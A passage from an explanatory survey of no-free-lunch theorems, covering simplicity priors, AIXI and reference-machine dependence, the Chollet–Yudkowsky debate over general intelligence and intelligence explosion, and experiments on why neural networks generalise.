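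Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, first proved that a free lunch exists for learning. Suppose a learner is given the labels, each 0 or 1, of all but a few inputs. If those labels are all 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. The function that is 1 everywhere has a short description, so its prior probability stays above a fixed level however many inputs there are. A function with an exception among the unseen inputs needs extra bits to specify where the exception is, so its probability shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With enough inputs, this learner has an average error below one half. The advantage may be tiny, and they call this first result "extremely weak".

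Their second result is much more useful. It concerns a learner that always picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. If the examples are a small, randomly chosen part of a large and simply described set of inputs, the learner's error on the other inputs is at most about

2 × (description length of the true function) / (number of examples).

For a function with a 500-bit description and 100,000 examples, that is about 1%. The full bound also contains constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at roughly 100 to 500 bits each. These could raise the figure to about 2%.

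This bound holds for each function separately, not just on average over problems. It is compatible with Wolpert's theorem because most functions are nearly patternless. A patternless function on a million inputs takes about a million bits to describe, so with 100,000 examples the formula gives 20, which guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed 1.

The examples also have to cover the inputs well. Lattimore and Hutter consider the 16 strings of four bits, each labelled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0, and will then be wrong about the other eight. If a coin flip determines whether it sees each label, it will very likely find the right rule. With so few strings, the choice of reference machine could change these results, but Lattimore and Hutter expect this problem to disappear with more than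 about 1,000. They doubt that even the best learner would do well with badly chosen examples, however simple the world is.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, asked the same question about search. They argue that if an unknown program generated a function, a uniform prior is a poor way to express ignorance about that function. They consider it more natural to choose the program's bits by coin flips than to choose the scores in the table that way.

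Everitt and colleagues prove that, under this prior, some optimisers beat others whenever there are enough candidates. Among the functions with a single good candidate, the needle, the function whose needle comes first has a description of fixed length. For some other needle positions, the description needs about as many bits as the candidate's label, so the function is far less probable. All these functions have the same tally of scores, so Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie would require them to be equally probable. Everitt and colleagues also prove that optimisers differ on a measure that people care about, the average number of evaluations needed to find the maximum.

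The same needles limit how good any optimiser can be. If all *n* positions for the needle are equally likely, any method needs (*n* + 1)/2 evaluations on average, by Igel and Toussaint's formula. The simplicity prior gives at least a fixed share *c* of its weight to this situation, whatever the number of candidates. Therefore, the average number of evaluations over all functions is at least

*c* × (*n* + 1)/2.

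If *c* is one in a million and there are 10¹⁵ candidates, every method needs at least 500 million evaluations on average. A method might still find the maximum almost immediately on nearly every function, because a few extremely long searches can raise the average this far.

Everitt and colleagues prove a similar limit for any optimiser that a computer can run, and for many other measures of performance. A short program can simulate the optimiser on every possible function and output the one on which it does worst. That function is therefore nearly as simple as the optimiser, and the prior gives it a fixed share of the weight. They warn against overinterpreting this result. For an optimiser with a 100-bit description, the share is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so with 10¹⁵ candidates the limit is far below a single evaluation.

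These bounds show that a simple function is not necessarily easy to optimise, and they do not rule out large differences between methods at realistic problem sizes. Everitt and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that an optimiser, unlike a predictor, must choose between using each evaluation to learn about the function and using it on the candidate that currently looks best. One evaluation may not serve both purposes.

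### What computable methods can do

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run for ever without producing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify them all. Running more programs for longer improves the estimate of the weights, but it never shows how much weight is still missing.

Some computable predictors, including ones based on data compression, work on a wide range of sequences. In 2006, Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* showed that none can be both simple and universal. The proof resembles the worst-case construction for optimisers. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor at each step and output the symbol it did not predict, producing a sequence on which the predictor is wrong every time. This program is barely longer than the predictor. A predictor that uses chance has the same problem,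 because the sequence can always continue with the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability.

Solomonoff induction escapes because nobody can compute its predictions, so no program can generate the sequence that always contradicts them.

It follows that powerful predictors must be complex. For example, a predictor that can eventually learn every sequence with a description of up to 10,000 bits must itself take about 10,000 bits to describe. Legg also showed that such predictors exist and need not be much longer than that. Finding one is difficult, though, because beyond a complexity that Legg estimated at around 1,000 bits, a given system of axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor has this ability. This is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements have no proof.

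Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that becomes all 0s, however complicated its beginning. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are also very slow to generate. Legg proved that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute once *n* is large. For the hundredth symbol, that limit is more than 10³⁰ steps.

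That predictor is too slow to use, because it runs an exponentially growing number of programs for up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. Any predictor fast enough to use will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate than the predictions do. Legg's results therefore rule out a practical predictor that works on every simple sequence, but they don't show that anyone would encounter the sequences that practical predictors fail on.

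Another approach, Leonid Levin's universal search, is to search for programs that solve a given problem. It suits problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each *l*-bit program a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, and stops when one of them outputs a correct solution. Universal search is as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a constant factor, but if that program has 100 bits and takes one second, the search may take 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or about 4 × 10²² years.

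Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed most of that factor. Hutter's algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem and runs three processes at once:

- The first, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit.
- The second, also with 10%, calculates those time limits for the case at hand.
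- The third, with 80%, runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

For any program *p* with a provable time limit *t*, the total running time is at most

5 × *t* + *d* × (time to calculate *t*) + *c*,

where *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on the size of the case. For instance, nobody knows how fast it is possible to multiply two large tables of numbers. If a much faster method than the known ones exists and has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm is already within a factor of five of its time limit for large enough tables.

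The tables would have to be extremely large because the constants involved are "tremendous", as Hutter puts it. The constant *c* doubles with every bit in the proof that *p* works. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, *c* is more than 10³⁰² steps.

Neither search method conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, because both start with a full description of the problem and so are not black-box searches.

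Hutter also designed a computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, that considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t*. Its computing time is proportional to *t* × 2ˡ, which makes it impractical for all but the shortest programs.

### Choosing the reference machine

There may be no single ideal for real systems to approximate. This is a more basic objection than incomputability, which might be tolerable if such an ideal could be approximated. For prediction, changing the reference machine raises the limit on mistakes by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

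Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy, including doing nothing. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0. The prior gives about 99% of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward after the agent's first departure from it. While the agent follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this environment, so its belief in it stays at about 99%. The expected value of departing is therefore at most about 0.01, and AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

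The bias behind this is small when measured in bits. With these numbers, the dogmatic machine can run any program written for the ordinary one if the program is made about 7 bits longer. That would raise the limit on Solomonoff induction's mistakes by about seven, but it can determine everything AIXI does. This is because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicts, while an agent does not see what would have followed the actions it avoids.

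In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each symbol it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third symbol right, which is worse than tossing a coin. AIXI keeps to this policy because the prior leads it to expect that deviating would lose it future rewards. If it cares only about the next reward, it learns to predict well.

Intelligence scores also depend on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter found a reference machine on which its universal intelligence is arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They also examined a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this standard, including AIXI, because for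 each policy there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does. They concluded that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a prior under which AIXI*tl* never acts.

More exploration can overcome a bad prior. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. This is false for some priors, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good exploration method can reduce the problem. One such agent, BayesExp, approaches optimal average performance on every reference machine. To do so, it must sometimes take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It may also fall into a trap it cannot escape, and it would still count as optimal by this standard because nothing better is possible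 inside the trap.

The obvious alternative is to rule out strange machines. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another option is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody would have to choose the standard machine. Their 7-bit example also suggests that short translators would not exclude every dogmatic prior.

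By 2015, it was clear that general methods exist in theory once someone has fixed a prior. For any reference machine, Solomonoff induction learns to predict every computable sequence with a limited number of mistakes, which no method could do if all sequences were equally likely. But the mathematics does not determine which machine to use. Everitt and colleagues' main argument, that programs generate the functions we meet, supports spreading the weight over programs but gives no reason to measure their length in one language rather than another. Ebtekar and colleagues returned to this problem in 2026 with a version of Solomonoff induction that measures length relative to the information a learner already has. Without some such argument, anyone who uses a simplicity prior must still show that it suits the world, as Wolpert demanded.

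## The theorems enter the debate about superintelligence, 2008 to 2022

Legg and Hutter built their definition of intelligence on a prior over all computable environments. In a series of blog posts in October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a looser definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. On this view, a system is more intelligent if it achieves its goals better, handles more kinds of problem, and uses fewer resources.

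This definition does not require success on every possible problem. But nine years later, François Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist, as part of a case that machines cannot rapidly improve themselves far beyond the human level. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether the theorem applies to the kind of generality Yudkowsky had in mind.

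### Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* starts with a set of possible outcomes and an optimiser that prefers some of them to others. The optimiser's power is the improbability of doing as well by picking an outcome at random, expressed in bits:

log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose a baker chooses among 1,024 recipes and ends up with the fourth best. Four recipes, including the chosen one, are at least that good. That is 1 in 256 of the recipes, or 8 bits. Each further bit halves the share of recipes that are at least as good as the one chosen.

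The measure uses a random pick as its baseline, so it is easy to relate to the theorem for search. Suppose there are many trillions of candidates, all with different scores, and every arrangement of the scores is equally likely. The best of 100 candidates then averages about 7.5 bits, and the best of a million about 20.8, whichever method picks them. A method that reaches 40 bits in 100 evaluations has almost certainly exploited a pattern, since the chance of doing so without one is about 1 in 11 billion.

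Yudkowsky took the theorems to show that thinking is useless in a universe without order, and added that optimising is just as useless for someone whose preferences have no order. For example, a person who ranked recipes by rolling dice would gain nothing from knowing how flour and sugar behave.

Using the measure also requires knowing the optimiser's goal. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so it would count as 30 bits of optimisation for someone who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore proposes attributing a goal only when stating the goal, and how good the optimiser is at reaching it, shortens the total description of what happens.

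The measure does not reflect how hard an outcome is to find for someone who understands the task. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, a reader named Toby compared printing 10 million identical bits with printing 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. Far more strings are pleasant songs, so the second task takes fewer bits, even though composing a song is much harder than writing the few lines of code that the first requires.

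Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. That task would be the harder of the two for a searcher who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed. The measure therefore fits blind search better than it fits how people usually solve problems, using what they know about the task.

The word "cross-domain" excludes systems like Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Yudkowsky compared people with bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither animal builds both, but a person can watch them and learn to do either. Yudkowsky also wanted the definition to credit shortcuts that a narrow test would miss, as when someone in a real conflict might take the opponent's queen off the board by hand.

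Toby asked which domains counted, noting that the no-free-lunch theorems meant it was "presumably not" all of them. Yudkowsky gives only a rough answer in his posts, that humans operate on fairly simple processes in an orderly universe. Specifying the range of environments precisely brings back the problem of choosing a prior. In the same year, Hibbard (2008) proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure, and argued that the original measure is biased without a restriction on the choice of reference machine.

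### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky included efficiency because a blind search can achieve any number of bits if it runs long enough. Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments. He thought human engineers with the same resources would produce far better designs, so a measure of intelligence should not rank natural selection above them just because it has had more time. He therefore suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

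The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division makes little sense. He recommended a production function, which describes how a system's output on a particular task depends on its inputs and features. One can then ask how much the output would change if a single input, such as memory or computing time, changed.

Yudkowsky responded with an example that shows why the simple ratio fails. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations, and another 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion calculations. But the 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than the 40-bit one, so blind search would need about a trillion times as many tries to hit it. Doubling the calculations would not normally be enough, so the second mind is probably much better designed.

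Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. But he doubted that production functions would solve the problem, because the inputs and outputs of thinking are hard to add up. For example, two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Market prices could supply a common unit, but somebody still has to work out what things are worth, and data on the market value of intelligence cover only the human range.

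A partial ordering is enough to define superintelligence. A machine that did far better than people in nearly every field with similar resources would rank above them, even if no one calculated a ratio. Hanson's question matters more for predicting how fast machines could improve, because that depends on how much extra ability each extra unit of computing, research or experiment produces. Yudkowsky (2013) also took up this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and proposed that each side of the debate state its assumptions as curves of return on investment.

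### Chollet's argument of 2017

An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until machines are far ahead of people. Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* appeared in 2017. In the passages that MIRI quotes, the argument that begins with the theorem runs roughly as follows:

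1. No problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.
2. Therefore, there is no general intelligence.
3. Therefore, every intelligence is specialised for a particular problem, and depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing.
4. Therefore, nobody can increase an agent's intelligence without limit by improving only its brain.
5. Therefore, an AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own design.

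In steps 1 and 2, "general" means better than other methods on a uniform average over all possible functions, and the theorem shows that no method is general in this sense. The meaning changes between steps 2 and 3. Concluding that an intelligence depends on one kind of body and upbringing requires showing that it lacks broad competence. A system that does no better than blind search when averaged over all possible functions can still learn to control any body that an engineer is likely to build.

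Step 4 has a separate gap, because being specialised does not limit how good a system can become at its task. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, could only play Go, but in three days it taught itself to play far better than any human.

Chollet supported step 4 with the analogy that speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not increase output if the rest of the line stays the same. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, a commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* answered that a better processor makes a computer faster even if the keyboard and mouse stay the same. Which analogy is better depends on whether the brain is the bottleneck, and the theorem provides no information about that.

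Chollet also gave evidence that does not depend on the theorem. He argued that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things. He thought that civilisation, with its books and computers, solves the hardest problems, which no individual could solve. He also claimed scientific progress has been roughly linear, because each advance creates new bottlenecks. If these claims are right, they support steps 4 and 5 directly, and the essay would have been stronger without steps 1 and 2.

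Erik Hoel of Columbia University took a similar view in the same year. Scaruffi, in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, quotes Hoel as writing that "superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches". Hoel argues that a mutation that suits an organism to one environment makes it less suited to others. Such trade-offs are common, but the theorem guarantees that losses equal gains only across the set of all possible environments, nearly all of which have no pattern. A species or a machine could therefore improve in every environment it will ever meet and do worse only in environments that do not exist.

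### Two replies from computer scientists

In his December 2017 blog post *Quickies*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable critiques in Chollet's essay but thought it came nowhere near the standard computer scientists expect of an impossibility proof. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the near-certainty of the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the other side.

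The computer scientist Boaz Barak was more sympathetic, though he did not discuss the theorem. He agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals change history. But he rejected Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear, arguing that science has accelerated because people use its results to do more science. He also observed that discoveries would come faster if someone could simulate a larger population of average humans at a higher speed. Such a simulation would need no more generality than humans already have.

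The critics disagreed with each other about the pace of science. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent progress had not sped up, but he blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hold back a single unified machine. This part of the dispute is about history and economics, and the theorems do not settle it.

### A ladder of predictors

Yudkowsky wrote MIRI's reply to Chollet. Its most useful part explains how one method can be more general than another without beating chance on every problem. He compares four ways of predicting a sequence of heads and tails. The first always gives heads a probability of 0.73. This is ideal if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but the prediction never changes, even if the coin lands heads much more or less often than that.

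The second is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes at the start that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

This is the share of heads in the record after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. Before any tosses it is 1/2, and after four heads in a row it is 5/6. After 146 heads in 200 tosses it is 147/202, or about 0.73, so by then the rule predicts nearly as well as the predictor that was given the answer in advance.

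The third predictor is a person, who can also notice patterns in the order of the tosses. The table gives the probability of heads on the next toss after three kinds of 200-toss sequence.

| Predictor | 146 heads in no particular order | 14 heads in no particular order | Heads, tails, tails, repeated (next is tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
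| A person keeping count | About 0.73 | About 0.07 | Close to 0 |

The fourth is Solomonoff induction, which would eventually learn all of these sequences and any other that a short program can generate, such as the binary digits of π. Each predictor learns a wider range of orderly sequences than the one before.

A calculation for ten tosses shows that none of this contradicts the theorem. Someone who always says 50% gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. Laplace's rule gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11, which is 93 times as much. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other sequences get less, and each one with five heads gets only 1/2,772. The rule gives 112 of the sequences a probability higher than 1/1,024 and the other 912 a lower one.

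For ten tosses, Laplace's rule assigns most sequences a lower probability than a constant 50% forecast does, but never lower by a factor of more than about 2.7. For 1,000 tosses, the worst loss is a factor of about 25, while the largest gain is a factor of about 10²⁹⁸. Yudkowsky's comment that such a lunch may not be free but is "not all that expensive" seems fair, because a method can gain an enormous advantage in an orderly world while giving up very little in a patternless one.

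Chollet suggested that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and moving eyes. Yudkowsky used the same example to reply that a brain might be specialised in either of two ways. It might resemble the fixed guess of 0.73, which cannot learn anything else, or a version of Laplace's rule that also begins at 0.73 because it starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. If the true rate of heads is 7%, the second estimate falls to about 0.13 after 1,000 tosses and 0.08 after 10,000.

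Chollet's conclusion requires the first kind of specialisation, but the octopus example is equally compatible with the second, in which the brain only has a head start with human bodies. People learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which suggests that at least some human motor learning is of the second kind. Yudkowsky also pointed out that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it. An AI that took three days to learn to use an octopus's body would still be very capable.

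The ladder gives "more general" a clear meaning in an orderly world, but it does not show that anyone can build a machine that ranks above humans on it, since no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that such a machine can be built, and he saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to reason or do science. An important difference is that Go has exact rules and a program can play practice games at very little cost, whereas science often requires slow and expensive experiments.

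### Does the argument prove too much?

Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an entry in an online reference work, offers a quick way to reject arguments like Chollet's. A human brain is a physical system that solves problems, so the theorem applies to it as much as to a computer. Human intelligence works, so the theorem cannot rule out an intelligence that works at least that well. An argument that it rules out machine intelligence must be wrong, because the same argument would rule out human intelligence.

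Chollet has an answer to this, because he held that human intelligence is specialised for the problem of being human. On that view, the theorem shows only that human intelligence is not general, so human achievements are not a counterexample. The charge therefore fails against steps 1 and 2.

But this answer makes lacking general intelligence much less of a limitation. If specialised brains can discover physics and land on the Moon, a machine could be specialised in the same sense and still do those things better than people. A defender who accepts that humans are specialised needs another reason to think machines cannot surpass them.

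Yudkowsky also made a version of the charge against steps 3 to 5, asking why the argument would not show that humans cannot be far more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees and humans both have specialised brains, particular bodies and an environment they depend on, but only humans have built rockets. The abilities of the smartest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to what a different brain could do, and the same may be true of the smartest human.

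The best response for Chollet's side is that much of the human lead comes from culture accumulated over thousands of years. A person raised alone in the wilderness would not build a rocket either. This is a serious point, but step 4 still fails. Chimpanzees that live among people do not become engineers, so the brain matters too. An AI could also learn from what people have already written down. How far it could go without new experiments, tools and institutions is an empirical question.

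The reply that our universe is orderly has limits. Arbital counts the second law of thermodynamics among no-free-lunch results, and that law does rule out perpetual-motion machines in the real world. A theorem applies only if the real world meets its conditions. The world plainly does not meet the condition of a uniform average, which is enough to block Chollet's inference. But as Wolpert argued, knowing that the world is not uniform does not by itself show that a particular method suits it.

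### What Chollet kept in 2019

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet noted that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which does not fit our universe. His critics had made a similar point two years earlier. He still held that generality is always relative to a range of tasks, which he called a scope, and that humans are specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest tour through a set of points but bad at finding the longest. However, he accepted that artificial systems could go beyond human intelligence.

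Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a scope of tasks. Skill alone is a poor guide, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or large amounts of practice. A chess program may play brilliantly because its programmers wrote good rules or because it has practised for millions of games, and in neither case does its play show that it could learn something else quickly. Leaving out some weights and technical details, his formula averages the following quantity over the tasks in the scope:

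(value of the skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

If two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that one scores half as high.

Chollet's measure has the same form as Yudkowsky's proposal, but it divides by what the system knew and saw rather than by resources such as computing time. Hanson's objection still applies to some extent, since it is not obvious that a unit of built-in knowledge should count the same as a unit of practice. Chollet expresses both as description lengths, which gives them a common unit, but description length is incomputable.

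The paper also introduced ARC, a test made up of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy, designed to resist memorisation and brute force. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, which describes the later versions, still uses Chollet's definition and says that artificial general intelligence would match the learning efficiency of humans. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on these tests can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which supports Chollet's claim that accuracy alone leaves out something important.

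The choice of tasks remains a weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for that puzzle. Chollet's own principle that generality is relative to a scope implies the same caution. A high score on ARC is evidence about the scope that ARC covers, and anyone who draws wider conclusions has to show that other tasks are similar.

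### Defending the theorems' relevance

Some forum users defended Chollet's first two steps without accepting his conclusion. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, one wrote that no intelligent algorithm outperforms random search on most problems, and that if general intelligence means optimising on all problems, only random search and similar algorithms have it. The second claim is at best true by definition. Another user replied that it doesn't matter to people in this universe whether a machine would be helpless in a completely random one.

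The first claim is false as stated. Suppose that exactly one of four recipes is good and a baker can try three. There are four possible problems, one for each recipe that could be the good one, and a random choice of three succeeds with probability 3/4 in each. A baker who always tries the first three recipes succeeds in three of the problems and fails in the fourth. This baker beats random search on most of the problems, by 1/4 each, and loses on one by 3/4. Only the margins have to balance, as in Radcliffe and Surry's example with three methods.

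A more modest defence is that the theorem helps people say what they mean by intelligence. A contributor to *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, another forum thread, called it "tangentially relevant" for this reason. The theorem also helps people judge explanations of why a method works. An explanation that leaves out the problems the method is for must be incomplete, because the method would fail on other problems.

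*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong post, asked whether there might be a stronger limit than the existing theorems. It suggested that one system that performs well in many domains might be very hard to build, and that specialists might be far better. It dismissed the theorems themselves as uninteresting, since nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments.

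The post illustrates this with a toy model that scores social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplies the three scores to get a system's power. Suppose systems with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised is the best choice, even though multiplication penalises low scores. Specialists might also be hard to combine. If joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) produced only (21, 21, 5), the combined system would have a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 of either specialist.

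These numbers are invented, and they show only that such a limit is conceivable. In the comments, Wei Dai offered as evidence against it that humans have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution could produce a specialised intelligence for any of them. The post's author replied that humans may still be poor general intelligences by any objective measure, and that much of their success came from building on past knowledge. Even if the limit held, it would not make AI harmless. The post concluded that the most dangerous system might have minimal general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

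### What superintelligence would require

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes briefly explained the theorem in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. He imagined filling in a function's table by rolling a die once for each input, so that some entries give no hint about the others. Byrnes argued that inventing technology or carrying out a plan is nothing like guessing the results of these rolls. He disagreed about general intelligence with the neuroscientist Blake Richards, a sceptic about general AI, but acknowledged in his *Response to Blake Richards* that Richards had not made the mistake of treating the two as alike.

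Byrnes also described an AI with the abilities of the entire global research community, which would produce original scientific papers every few minutes in every field. He then imagined everyone in that community thinking 1,000 times as fast and able to copy themselves at will. Such a system would be compatible with the theorem, and everyone would readily call it superintelligent. Like Barak's simulated population, it needs only abilities that some human already has. The example shows that the theorem does not limit AI to near the human level, but it does not show that anyone could build or afford such a machine.

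An argument for superintelligence has to show that a machine could do much better than the best humans on nearly all the real problems that matter to people. It does not have to show that the machine would beat blind search when every possible function counts equally, or that it would match specialised programs at their own tasks. A machine that played chess worse than a dedicated program could run that program when it needed to win.

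The argument does require that human performance can be improved on. No machine can predict fair dice better than a person who says that each face has a chance of 1/6, and no machine can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. For a machine to outperform people in science, engineering or politics, there must be patterns that people have missed or use poorly, and the machine must be able to find and use them with the resources available. An argument for an intelligence explosion must also show that each improvement in AI helps enough in finding the next one to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

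## What neural networks show about real problems, 2017 to 2026

Real problems could all contain patterns and still each need a different method. The patterns in photographs might have nothing in common with those in airline delays, so a method that suits one would fail on the other. Neural networks offer a way to test this, because engineers use the same few designs for very different tasks.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps to reduce the formula's errors on a set of examples.

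### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. They then replaced the label of every training photograph with a random one and trained the same networks again. The table gives the results for networks trained without the usual precautions against overfitting (learning the quirks of the examples instead of a general pattern).

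| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (an image network) | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (an older image network) | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The last column illustrates Wolpert's theorem. Giving each photograph a random label is equivalent to choosing the target function uniformly from all possible functions, so with ten labels every learner averages 10% accuracy on unseen photographs.

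The photographs, networks and training procedure were the same in both runs, so the small Inception network's 86% depends on how the true labels relate to the photographs and on a bias in the network that happens to suit that relation.

The effect also occurs in large collections. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted the CIFAR-10 labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks memorised those and still learned part of the real pattern. Their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

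These results ruled out a popular explanation of why networks work. A learner that chooses from a short list of classifiers usually has a similar error on old and new examples, as in the earlier case of 1,000 classifiers. But a network that can fit any labels chooses from an enormous list. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network can fit any labelling of *n* examples, each described by *d* numbers, if it has 2*n* + *d* parameters. For 50,000 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 parameters, and the small Inception network has 1,649,402.

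Precautions such as penalising large parameters do not explain the results either. They raised the small Inception network's test accuracy by only about three percentage points, and the ImageNet network still learned about 90% of its random labels with them on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the same puzzle, that a network generalises well even though the set of functions it can learn is not simple.

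A follow-up, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), trained networks on photographs with random labels, then on new photographs with real labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it. This is consistent with the theorem, because random labels destroy the relation between photographs and labels but leave the patterns within the photographs intact. A network can learn some of those patterns while memorising the random labels, and they may be useful when it trains on real labels.

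### A bias towards simple functions

If a network can represent almost any function, something must make it settle on one that generalises. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the cause in untrained networks. Their network took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They set the parameters at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

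Some functions appeared over and over in the 10 billion draws. If all the functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in a billion billion. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is one third as frequent, and so on. The fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89. Extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, the curve implies probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude, though a sample of this size can confirm only the first ten or so.

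The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv score, based on how well a function's list of 128 outputs compresses. Other stand-ins for description length, such as the length of the function's shortest logical formula, gave similar results. After training, the network generalised well when the target function was simple and badly when it was complex.

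This was a correlation, and something else about the network might have explained its success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this possibility in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by varying the strength of the bias in networks built from a different kind of unit. In these networks, a wider spread of random starting parameters weakens the bias towards simple functions. The researchers trained networks with a strong bias and networks with a weak one on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes on them, then tested them on the other 64.

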